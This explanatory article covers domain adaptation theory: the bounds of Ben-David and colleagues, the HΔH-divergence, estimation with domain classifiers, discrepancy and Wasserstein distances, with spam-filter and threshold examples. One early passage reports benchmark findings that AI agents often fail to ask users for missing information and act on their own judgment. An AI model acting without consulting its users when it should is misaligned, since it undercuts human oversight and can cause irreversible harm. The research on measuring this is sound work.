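# Domain adaptation bounds: what the difference between two data distributions says about error on new data

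## The problem: judging a model on data it was not trained on

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Much of its theory consists of domain adaptation bounds, which are upper limits on how often a model can be wrong on the new data. A typical bound is the sum of the model's error on data like its training data, a measure of how far the two kinds of data differ, and the error of the best single model for both. The bounds are meant for people who want to know whether a model still works on new data but have no correct answers for that data to check it against.

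*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a standard example, a spam filter. An email provider trains the filter on a large collection of its current users' messages, each marked as spam or not. Then a new user signs up. The provider can see this person's incoming mail, but none of it is marked. The old labels should help because users mostly agree on what counts as spam, but every user receives a different mix of mail. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a harsher version, in which someone trains a filter on a company mailbox and copies its settings to a home computer. There, the filter may well treat private letters as spam because their addresses and attachments are unfamiliar.

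The provider has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and wants to know what share of the new user's mail the filter will get wrong. Ordinary learning theory does not provide this, because its guarantees relate a model's error on a sample to its error on further data from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog (2018) point out in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that the inequality behind those guarantees limits how far a sample average strays from its own expected value, and has no bearing on the expected value under another distribution. A filter that errs on 1% of ten thousand fresh source messages could, as far as that theory goes, have any error rate on the new user's mail.

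The model's error on new data matters a good deal when a system can pass a hard case to somebody else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey on AI systems that use language models to carry out tasks, gives the best rule for doing so: the system should hand a case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If a human sorter gets 2% of some kind of message wrong, and the penalty for asking equals a 3% chance of error, the filter should decide alone until its expected error passes 5%. Applying the rule requires the model's error on the messages now coming in, but those messages have no labels.

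Current AI agents are poor at deciding whether to ask the user for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed for their tasks and measured whether they noticed. Agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging proposed actions.

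One proposed remedy is to ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that does this because some errors, such as a car crash, cannot be undone. The agent judges familiarity by the distance between its present situation and its past ones. This distance is a novelty score, a measure of how unlike the training data an input is. Novelty scores are easy to compute because they need no labels. However, the paper has to assume that knowledge transfers less reliably as situations grow less similar. Domain adaptation bounds are an attempt to work out how far the difference in the data limits error.

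### The terms

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over inputs paired with a labelling function f, which gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The function can also take values in between. In spam detection, for example, f(x) = 0.7 means that message x has a 70% probability of being spam. The training data come from the source domain S, and the new data come from the target domain T. A model, or hypothesis, h assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The learner picks h from a hypothesis class H, such as all the classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a threshold.

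The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a random source input, and the target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for a random target input. Replacing the labelling function with a second model h′ gives the disagreement of the two models, ε_S(h, h′) or ε_T(h, h′), which is the probability that they answer differently on a random input from that domain. Disagreement doesn't depend on the correct labels, so anyone with two models can estimate it from unlabelled mail, and most of the theory relies on this.

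The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. The density ratio of an input x, p_T(x)/p_S(x), is how many times as often x occurs in the target as in the source. An invented mailbox with four kinds of message illustrates all of these terms.

| Kind of message | Share of source mail | Share of target mail | Density ratio | Correct label | Filter h | Filter h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
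| Work thread | 60% | 10% | 1/6 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| Newsletter | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| Lottery scam | 20% | 20% | 1 | spam | spam | spam |
| Family photos | 0% | 40% | infinite | not spam | spam | not spam |

Family photos lie outside the support of the source distribution. Both filters have a source error of zero, so they agree on all source mail, and no amount of labelled source mail could help the learner choose between them. They disagree on 40% of target mail. Filter h has a target error of 40%, and filter h′ has a target error of zero.

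### Kinds of shift

In the mailbox example, only the mix of messages changed. Data can change in other ways, and the kind of change strongly affects what one can infer without target labels. Kouw and Loog separate the simple cases by factoring the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, either as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and letting one factor change at a time.

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same while the labelling rule changes. Kouw and Loog describe a system that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, where the list of what counts as a complication later grows. Under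 label shift, also called prior shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. For example, an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example of label shift. A pneumonia predictor is trained on X-rays at a time when 0.1% of patients have the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. The label shift assumption is that sick patients' X-rays look the same in January as before, and so do healthy patients' X-rays. Under this assumption, we can estimate the predictor's new error without labeling any January X-rays. Suppose, using invented rates, that it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. Both rates still hold in January, so the true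 share of sick patients q must satisfy 0.05 = 0.8q + 0.0002(1 − q). This gives a q of about 6.2%, which means the predictor's error has risen from 0.04% to about 1.3%.

Assuming covariate shift, with the flag as the only input, gives a different answer from the same data. In August about 80% of flagged patients had pneumonia. If that proportion still holds, 4.0% of January's patients are sick and the error is about 1.0%. The unlabelled data cannot settle which figure is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, no one can tell label shift from covariate shift by the data alone. Kouw and Loog note that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data, because learning how labels depend on inputs requires seeing the two together.

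The usual correction for covariate shift, which Lipton and colleagues credit to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, weights each source example by its density ratio so that the weighted source data resemble the target. This works poorly when a few examples get very large weights, and it cannot work for the family photos because there is no source example to weight. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation if the input distributions are too different or if no model in H has low error on both domains.

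### The central bound

Those two conditions reappear as the last two terms of the bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved. For every model h in the class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus half the HΔH-divergence between the domains, plus the joint error. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change, between source and target, in the disagreement of any two models in H:

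d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

Strictly, it is a supremum, since an infinite class may have no single worst pair. The name comes from the symmetric difference, written Δ, which is here the set of inputs where exactly one of two models outputs 1. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves.

For the invented mailbox, let H contain only the two filters. They disagree on none of the source data and 40% of the target data, so the divergence is 0.8 and half of it is 0.4. Filter h′ makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound on the target error of filter h is therefore 0 + 0.4 + 0, or 40%, which is exactly its target error. The bound for filter h′ is also 40%, although that filter is perfect, because the bound has to cover every model in the class.

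Two of the terms need no target labels. The provider can measure source error on marked messages that it kept out of training. The divergence depends only on disagreements between filters, so the provider can, in principle, estimate it from unmarked mail from both domains. With finite samples, the bound gains a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. Estimating the joint error, λ, does require target labels. If the new user regards newsletters as spam, the mail, the source error and the divergence stay the same, but the best model for both domains, filter h′, now gets 30% of target mail wrong. λ therefore rises from 0 to 0.3, and both the bound on filter h and its true target error rise to 70%. The provider could not detect this change from unmarked mail.

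Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires the target error of the best joint model, and that anyone with enough target labels to measure that error would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treat λ as negligible because a classifier that counts positive and negative words should do fairly well for any product. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, but they did not measure λ. Most of the bounds in the table that Redko and colleagues compiled also contain a term that cannot be estimated.

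The bound assumes very little. It holds under any of the shifts above, or several at once, and it does not require the two domains to share a labelling rule. Because it is so general, it limits target error only relative to λ. The pneumonia calculation produced an actual error rate, but it relied on a much stronger assumption.

### Where the bound came from

The measure of difference began in work on databases. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) wanted to detect when a stream of data starts to come from a new distribution. For instance, a maker of metal beams might want to know that beam strengths are drifting even while the number of defective beams holds steady. Their method compares a fixed window of older data with a sliding window of the latest data, so it needs a distance between distributions that can be estimated from samples. Total variation,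 the largest change in probability over all possible sets of inputs, is too sensitive for this. Two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5 can be 0.2 apart, and no practical sample would show it. Kifer and colleagues instead took the largest change over a collection of sets that the user cares about, doubled it, and called the result the A-distance. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, trace the same idea back to a 1996 book by Devroye and others.

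In 2006, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, introduced the distance to learning theory. The paper used one set for each model in the hypothesis class H, consisting of the inputs that the model labels 1. Mansour and colleagues call the result the first theoretical analysis of domain adaptation. In the paper, a domain was only a distribution over inputs, and the source and target shared one labelling rule. The bound used the full distance rather than half of it.

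Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues gave the theorem its present form in 2007, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They gave each domain its own labelling function and restated the theorem with what they called "a small correction". The 2006 proof compares the regions where two models disagree, but its distance covers only the regions where a single model answers 1. The HΔH-divergence covers the regions of disagreement. Later work usually cites the 2010 paper, which combined and extended the two earlier ones.

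## How the bound is derived

A model's target error equals its source error plus the difference in error between the two domains, which can be positive or negative. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls this difference "the price of changing distributions". The three-term bound limits the difference by comparing the model with the best joint model. Ben-David and colleagues first prove a simpler bound that directly compares the two domains' labelling functions, but they needed another because of its weaknesses.

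### The simpler bound

For any model h, whether or not it belongs to H, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

Here d₁ is the L1 or variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to any set of inputs. The last term is the average absolute difference between the labelling functions f_S and f_T over source inputs or target inputs, whichever average is smaller. When labels are deterministic, this is the share of inputs whose correct label differs between the domains.

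The proof gets from the source error of the model h to its target error in two steps. The first step keeps the source inputs but replaces the source's labelling function with the target's, which raises the error by at most the share of source inputs on which the two functions differ. The second step replaces the source inputs with target inputs. The error then changes only because the set of inputs that h gets wrong under the target's labelling function has a different probability in the two distributions. That set is unknown, so the proof allows for the largest difference in probability over all possible sets, which gives the d₁ term. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the share of target inputs on which the labelling functions differ, so the bound uses the smaller of the two shares.

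The factor of 2 inside d₁ is unnecessary because the largest change in any set's probability is the total variation, which is half of d₁. Feng and Tian (2024) state the bound in this tighter form in their lecture slides, *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*.

Ben-David and colleagues had two reasons for replacing d₁, and removing the factor of 2 addresses neither. One is that finite samples do not yield an accurate estimate of d₁ for arbitrary distributions, a problem they had already raised in their 2006 paper. Suppose someone draws two samples of 1,000 exact weights from the same continuous distribution. The samples will have no value in common. The set of values in the first sample therefore contains all of that sample and none of the second, so the estimated distance is 2, its maximum, although the true distance is 0. The estimate would still be 2 if each sample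 had a million draws.

The other reason is that d₁ is defined over every measurable set, while models from a limited class can only make mistakes on certain sets. Differences between the domains that cannot affect the error of any model in H still inflate the bound. Mansour and colleagues consider the L1 bound uninformative in general for a similar reason: the distance can be large even when adaptation is easy.

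### The three-term bound, line by line

The proof of the three-term bound relies on a triangle inequality for disagreement. If h gives the wrong answer on a message, any other model g must differ from h or from the correct label, because it cannot match both. So the error of h is at most the error of g plus the disagreement between h and g.

Let h* be the best joint model, the one in H whose source and target errors add up to λ. The proof begins on the target:

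ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

This line replaces the unknown target labels with h*'s predictions and adds the target error of h* to compensate. It overstates the target error of h whenever h* is wrong on a target input and h is right. If each input has only one possible label, the overstatement is exactly twice the probability of that event.

The next line moves the disagreement to the source:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|

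The absolute value removes the sign of the difference between the two disagreement rates. If h and h* disagree less often on the target than on the source, the bound still adds the size of that difference, even though it could subtract it.

Then comes the divergence:

|ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

The left side concerns one pair of models, h and h*, while the right side covers the worst pair in the class. The proof has to use the worst pair because h* is unknown, but the gap between the two sides can be very large.

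The last inequality returns to correct labels, this time on the source:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

This overstates the disagreement by twice the probability that both models are wrong on the same source input, because with two possible labels they agree when both are wrong.

Putting the lines together gives ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the two errors of h* add up to λ.

Any model in H can serve as h*, and the bound then has the sum of that model's two errors in place of λ. The best joint model makes this sum as small as possible. Feng and Tian also derive a version with the best target model as h*, which limits how much worse a model trained on source data can do on the target than the best model available for it.

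Comparing h with a single model on both domains can loosen the bound, which is easiest to see when the domains are identical. Suppose the best model in H is wrong on 10% of inputs. Its source error is 10%, the divergence is 0 and λ is 20%, because λ counts the same errors once for each domain. The three-term bound is then 30% for a model whose error is 10%. The simpler bound is 10%, so the three-term bound is not always tighter. Mansour and colleagues avoid this tripling by comparing h with two models, the best one for the source and the best one for the target. Their bound is also 10% here. Redko and colleagues report that the two approaches are not directly comparable in general. If the best target model does badly on the source, while a slightly worse one does well on both, the bound with λ can be lower.

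Mansour and colleagues also extend the argument from losses that only count answers as right or wrong to any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as the absolute error of a numerical prediction. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

*Euclid's Gift* (2025) repeats the derivation to support training vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning. The paper then drops λ, on the grounds that larger models and more data should eventually produce a model with negligible error on both kinds of task. This hope about future models does not make λ zero for current ones. Enlarging H can lower λ, but it also adds pairs of models, so the divergence stays the same or rises.

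### A worked example

Let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. In both domains, the correct label is 1 for inputs of 0.6 or more and 0 otherwise. The class H contains all thresholds, the models that output 1 for inputs at or above some cut-off and 0 below it. Training produced the threshold at 0.65, which is wrong only on inputs between 0.6 and 0.65.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
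|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.05 | The interval from 0.6 to 0.65 holds 5% of source inputs |
| Half the divergence | 0.5 | Thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of source inputs and on no target inputs |
| Joint error λ | 0 | The threshold at 0.6 is always right in both domains |
| Bound on target error | 0.55 | Sum of the three terms |
| True target error | 0.05 | The same interval holds 5% of target inputs |

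The bound is eleven times the true error. The best joint model never errs, so using its answers in place of the correct labels adds nothing to the bound in either domain. It disagrees with the trained model on 5% of inputs in both domains, so moving from target to source adds nothing either. The whole excess of 0.5 comes from replacing the trained model and the best joint model with the worst pair in H, the thresholds at 0 and 0.5.

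For some models, the full 0.5 is necessary. The threshold at 1.5 is wrong on 40% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs, so its bound of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.9 equals its target error.

The simpler bound is looser. The largest difference in probability over all sets is 0.5, so d₁ is 1 and the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of the HΔH-divergence. Replacing d₁ with total variation lowers the simpler bound to 0.55, the same as the HΔH bound, because the regions between thresholds capture the whole difference between these two domains.

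A small change to the inputs shows the benefit of comparing the domains only on sets where hypotheses in H can disagree. Suppose the source is uniform over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose third decimal is even, the target is uniform over those whose third decimal is odd, and the labels and trained model stay the same. The two domains have no inputs in common, so d₁ is 2 and the simpler bound is 2.05, or 1.05 with total variation. But thresholds can disagree only on intervals, and the source and target probabilities of any interval differ by at most 0.002. The three-term bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.002 + 0 = 0.052, and the true target error is 0.05.

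### What an upper bound permits one to infer

If the source error, the divergence and the joint error are all small, the target error must be small. The bound supports no other inference, so if any of the three is large, the target error could still be either small or large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes its own upper bound as a sufficient condition for adaptation to succeed. Someone who read the figure of 0.55 in the worked example as a forecast would expect the trained threshold to do worse than a coin toss, and would discard a model that is right 95% of the time.

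The inference also works in reverse once somebody has target labels. If the target error is high, at least one of the terms must be high too. In the mailbox example where the new user regards newsletters as spam, a provider who measured filter h's target error of 70% could subtract half the divergence, 0.4, and conclude that λ is at least 0.3.

The bound is also a poor way to choose between models. The divergence and λ are the same for every model in the class, so the bound ranks models by source error alone and cannot distinguish the two mailbox filters.

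By definition, no model's source and target errors add up to less than λ. Even without the bound, a model with almost no source error must therefore have a target error of roughly λ or more, so a large λ means a high target error for such a model. A large divergence does not imply that the target error is high.

### Adding some labelled target data

Suppose the new user begins to mark messages as spam. The provider now has m labelled messages, of which a share β come from the target. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the model with the lowest weighted error on these messages:

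α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error)

The learner uses only the new user's mail when α = 1 and only the old users' mail when α = 0. Setting α equal to β gives every message the same weight.

A model's weighted error differs from its target error by 1 − α times the gap between its source and target errors. The three-term proof limits this gap to ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ, and it works equally well with the domains swapped. If ĥ is the model that the learner picks and h_T* is the model in H with the lowest target error, then with high probability

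ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + sampling term + 2(1 − α)(½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ)

The factor of 2 appears because the proof converts between weighted error and target error twice, once for each of these models. The sampling term is smallest when α equals β and grows as α moves away from β, because giving a few messages a lot of weight makes the estimate noisier. Raising α above β therefore reduces the harm from unsuitable source data but increases the noise.

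Ben-David and colleagues work out the best balance between source and target data. Let A be half the divergence plus λ, and let d be the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of how rich a class of models is. Training on m_T target examples alone leaves a sampling error of about √(d/m_T), ignoring constants and logarithms. Source data can reduce this sampling error, but they add a possible error of A that more source data cannot remove. Once m_T reaches d/A², the sampling error is no larger than A, and the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data.

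Their figures come from Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target. The classifiers use 1,600 words and two-word phrases, so d is 1,601. Blitzer and colleagues had estimated the distance between DVD reviews and clothing reviews at 0.715, and A equals this distance if λ is taken as zero. The threshold is then 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews. Beyond that number, even an unlimited supply of DVD reviews would not lower the bound. Applied to the other distances in the 2007 paper, the same formula gives a higher threshold for sources closer to clothing.

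| Source reviews | Estimated distance from clothing | Clothing reviews at which the source stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | about 2,630 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | about 3,130 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | about 8,010 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.336 | about 14,180 |

Below the threshold, the best α lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 clothing reviews and 2,500 DVD reviews, the formula gives an α of about 0.53, so each clothing review counts about 2.8 times as much as a DVD review.

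These numbers shouldn't be used to decide how much data to collect, because restoring the constants and logarithms from the theorem would raise every threshold more than fiftyfold. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numerical values, and they were testing whether it has the right shape. In each of their comparisons, the α that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low error on test reviews, and this α rose as they added labelled clothing reviews.

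## The divergence term: what it measures and how it is estimated

The divergence term, like the estimated distances between kinds of product review, is based on how easily a classifier can tell two kinds of data apart. The easier this is, the further apart the two domains are. The term measures this difference relative to a class of models, and the choice of class affects both its value and the amount of data needed to estimate it.

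### The class determines what the divergence can detect

Besides the HΔH-divergence, Ben-David and colleagues define the H-divergence, which concerns single models. It is twice the largest difference between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs that a model in H labels 1:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · max |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]| over all h in H

The HΔH-divergence is the H-divergence computed with the class HΔH in place of H. HΔH has one function for each pair of models in H, which outputs 1 where the two models disagree and 0 where they agree.

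Both divergences lie between 0 and 2. Suppose H contains only two models, one that labels every message spam and one that labels no message spam. They disagree on every message in any mailbox, so the HΔH-divergence is 0 however much two mailboxes differ. If H instead contains every function, any set of inputs is the region where some pair of models disagrees, so the divergence equals the full variation distance d₁ and has the same problems.

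Practical classes lie in between. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of samples, one well separated and one mixed together. Both a linear and a nonlinear classifier separated the first pair. On the mixed pair, the linear classifier failed and the nonlinear one did fairly well. The mixed samples are therefore close together for a class of linear models and far apart for a richer class.

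*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) extends the H-divergence to learners that train on many domains and must do well on new ones. It adds an error level τ to the definition and proves that if this refined divergence between domains is small, the "domain shattering dimension" is also small. That dimension determines how many training domains a learner needs.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

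A domain classifier is a model that guesses whether an input came from the source or the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the error of the best domain classifier in H gives the H-divergence between two samples. In practice, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.
2. Mark every source input 0 and every target input 1. These marks have nothing to do with the labels of the original task, such as spam.
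3. Train a classifier on some of the inputs to predict the marks.
4. On the remaining inputs, find the share of source inputs that it marks 1 and the share of target inputs that it marks 0. The average of these two shares is the balanced error e.
5. Compute d = 2(1 − 2e).

The formula follows from the definition. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when it labels an input as target, and it mislabels a fraction a of source inputs and a fraction b of target inputs. It then outputs 1 on a fraction a of the source and 1 − b of the target. The difference is 1 − a − b, which equals 1 − 2e, where e is the average of a and b. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference over the classifiers in H.

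Averaging the two error rates matters when the samples differ in size. If 90% of the inputs come from the source, a classifier that always answers "source" is right 90% of the time without distinguishing source from target. Its balanced error is 50%, which correctly gives a divergence of 0.

| Balanced accuracy of the domain classifier | Balanced error e | Estimated divergence d | Half the divergence |
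|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows how much the estimate adds to the bound on target error. Even a mediocre domain classifier, with 75% accuracy, adds 50 percentage points, which leaves the bound no better than the error of random guessing. The estimate adds 10 points or less only if no domain classifier in the class exceeds 55% accuracy. Zhao notes that the bound is loose whenever a domain classifier can easily distinguish the two domains.

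### Why a small estimate certifies nothing

The bound requires an estimate at least as large as the true divergence, but training a domain classifier gives one that is too small, for two reasons.

First, the domain classifier usually comes from H, while the bound requires the best one in HΔH. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], target inputs are uniform on [0.25, 0.75], and H contains the threshold models. The best domain classifier in H labels everything from 0.25 upwards as target. It classifies all target inputs and 25% of source inputs correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5% and half the estimated divergence is 0.25. But the thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on half of source inputs and all target inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5.

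Using the smaller estimate, from H, can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the correct label is 1 for inputs of 0.25 or more, and the model is the threshold at 0.75. Its source error is 0.5, and λ is 0 because the threshold at 0.25 is always right. The supposed bound is then 0.75, but the model's target error is 1 because it labels every target input wrongly.

The second reason is that training may not find the best classifier in H. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear domain classifiers by minimising a smooth substitute for the error count, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general. They acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound, while the theorem requires an upper bound, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

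Mansour and colleagues describe an exact search that lists every way linear classifiers can divide a sample. Its running time grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of twice the number of dimensions. For 10,000 reviews, each represented by 1,600 word counts, that is 10,000 to the power of 3,200, or 1 followed by 12,800 zeros.

A domain classifier may therefore score 52% because the domains are close or because it was poorly trained, so a low score cannot establish that the bound is useful. A high score can rule out a useful bound. If a single classifier in the class separates fresh inputs with 90% accuracy, the divergence is at least about 1.6, and better training could only raise the estimate.

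### How many inputs the estimate needs

Even an exact calculation on two samples would leave the error from sampling. For m unlabelled inputs from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues add this term to the bound:

4 √( (2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here d is the VC dimension of H, the logarithm is natural, and δ is the maximum probability that the guarantee fails. Thresholds on a line are one of the simplest classes, with a VC dimension of 1. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2 × 9.90 + 3.69 = 23.5, so even for this class the term is 4 × √0.00235, or about 0.19, an allowance of 19 percentage points.

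For the product reviews, d was 1,601 and each kind of product had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000 reviews, the term is about 9.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this term alone makes the bound vacuous. By the formula of Ben-David and colleagues, the unlabelled sample was far too small to justify omitting the term, but they left it out of their calculation on the grounds that the sample was large.

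| VC dimension | Inputs per domain | Sampling term | Inputs per domain needed for a term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.19 | about 42,000 |
| 1,601 | 5,000 | 9.7 | about 98 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 22 | about 83 billion |

The theorem is somewhat loose here. The bound contains only half the divergence, so half the sampling term would be enough, though that is still 4.9 for the reviews. The formula also has to hold for every pair of distributions, and the error on a particular pair is usually much smaller, by an amount the theorem does not give.

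### What this means for large networks

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so the third row of the table describes a small network by current standards. A network large enough to fit any labels on its training sample can also separate the source sample from the target sample perfectly, even if both came from the same distribution. The measured divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous even without the sampling term.

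A large network can memorise which distribution each sampled input came from, which makes the sample divergence too high to be useful. Testing the domain classifier on fresh inputs removes this effect, but the resulting estimate may be lower than the true divergence.

Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the sample. This usually gives tighter bounds because it reflects the actual data. It doesn't help with a class that can fit every labelling, because such a class has a complexity of at least 1 on their scale, and their estimate multiplies this by 4, or by 2 if the constant is tightened.

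One way to shrink the class is to keep a network's representation fixed and let H contain only linear classifiers on top of it. With 512 features, the VC dimension is 513. A million unlabelled inputs per domain then give a sampling term of about 0.49, compared with 1.9 for 50,000 inputs. The bound then applies only to those linear classifiers, and λ becomes the lowest joint error among them. Another approach fixes the trained model and varies only the model it is compared with.

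### Discrepancy distance: other kinds of loss

The HΔH-divergence counts answers as the same or different. This is too crude for a model that predicts a house price, where an error of £1,000 should count for less than one of £100,000. Mansour and colleagues therefore define the discrepancy distance for any loss function L:

disc_L(S, T) = max |E_S L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_T L(h(x), h′(x))| over all pairs h, h′ in H

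When the loss L is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence and just as hard to compute. It can be easier to compute with other losses. For example, suppose the models are linear with one input, h(x) = wx, where w lies between −1 and 1, and L is the squared difference. The squared difference between two such models is at most 4x², so the discrepancy is four times the absolute difference between the two domains' average values of x², which is easy to estimate from samples.

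In this example, the discrepancy can also be 0 when the two distributions are very different. If source inputs are always −1 or 1, and target inputs are uniform between −√3 and √3, the average of x² is 1 in both domains, so the discrepancy is 0. For this class and this loss, how much two models disagree depends on the input distribution only through that average.

The discrepancy bound also has a different term for the labels. Let h_S* be the model in H with the lowest source error and h_T* the one with the lowest target error. For a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

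ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc_L(S, T) + ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*)

The last two terms replace λ. They are the error of the best target model and its disagreement with the best source model on source inputs. Like λ, they require target labels.

This bound can be much higher than the one with λ. Suppose H contains two models. The first is always right on the source and wrong on 1% of the target. The second is wrong on half the source and always right on the target. The first model makes λ 0.01, while the two terms that replace λ add up to 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.49. For the first model, whose true target error is 0.01, the bound with λ is therefore 0.50, and Mansour and colleagues' bound is 0.99.

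To improve training, Mansour and colleagues also weight the source examples to make the discrepancy as small as possible. In one dimension, with threshold models, each source point's weight is proportional to the number of target points between it and the next source point. Weights can't make up for missing data, though. In the invented mailbox, no weighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.4, the share of family photos in the target mail.

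For models that use kernels, including support vector machines, there is a guarantee that holds at every input instead of on average. It compares the model an algorithm learns from source data with the one it would learn from labelled target data. At any input, the losses of the two models differ by at most κσ√(disc/β), where κ depends on the kernel, σ depends on how steep the loss is, and β is the strength of the penalty on complicated models. The result assumes that the target's labelling function belongs to H and that both domains label the source sample in the same way.

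### Wasserstein distance: how far the inputs have moved

Redko and colleagues place several of these measures in one family, the integral probability metrics. Each metric is defined by a set of functions, and its value is the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in the set. The set HΔH gives half the HΔH-divergence, and the set of all functions whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs gives the Wasserstein distance W₁.

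If we picture the source distribution as a pile of sand and the target distribution as the shape the pile should take, W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel.

The first bound of this kind came from *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016), which covers models from a space of smooth functions. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives a version for models with a Lipschitz constant of at most K, meaning that the output changes by at most K per unit of distance:

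ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K · W₁(S, T) + λ

The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two such models can change twice as fast as either model. A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound applies to models whose scores change gradually.

The Wasserstein bound limits how abruptly models can change instead of limiting the size of the class. In the earlier example, the source inputs have an even third decimal and the target inputs have an odd one. For the class of all functions, half the divergence is 1, so the divergence bound is vacuous. But each input needs to move only 0.001 to turn the source distribution into the target, so W₁ is 0.001. If the input must change by at least 0.1 for a model's score to rise from 0 to 1, K is 10, and the shift adds only 2KW₁ = 0.02 to the bound, however many models the class contains.

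The weakness is that K can be very large. The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of 1,024, and the same tiny shift then adds about 2 to the bound. A large shift also adds a lot to the bound, even for a fairly smooth model. If source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5], W₁ is 0.5, so a K of 10 adds 10. The HΔH-divergence of threshold classifiers adds only 0.5 for the same shift.

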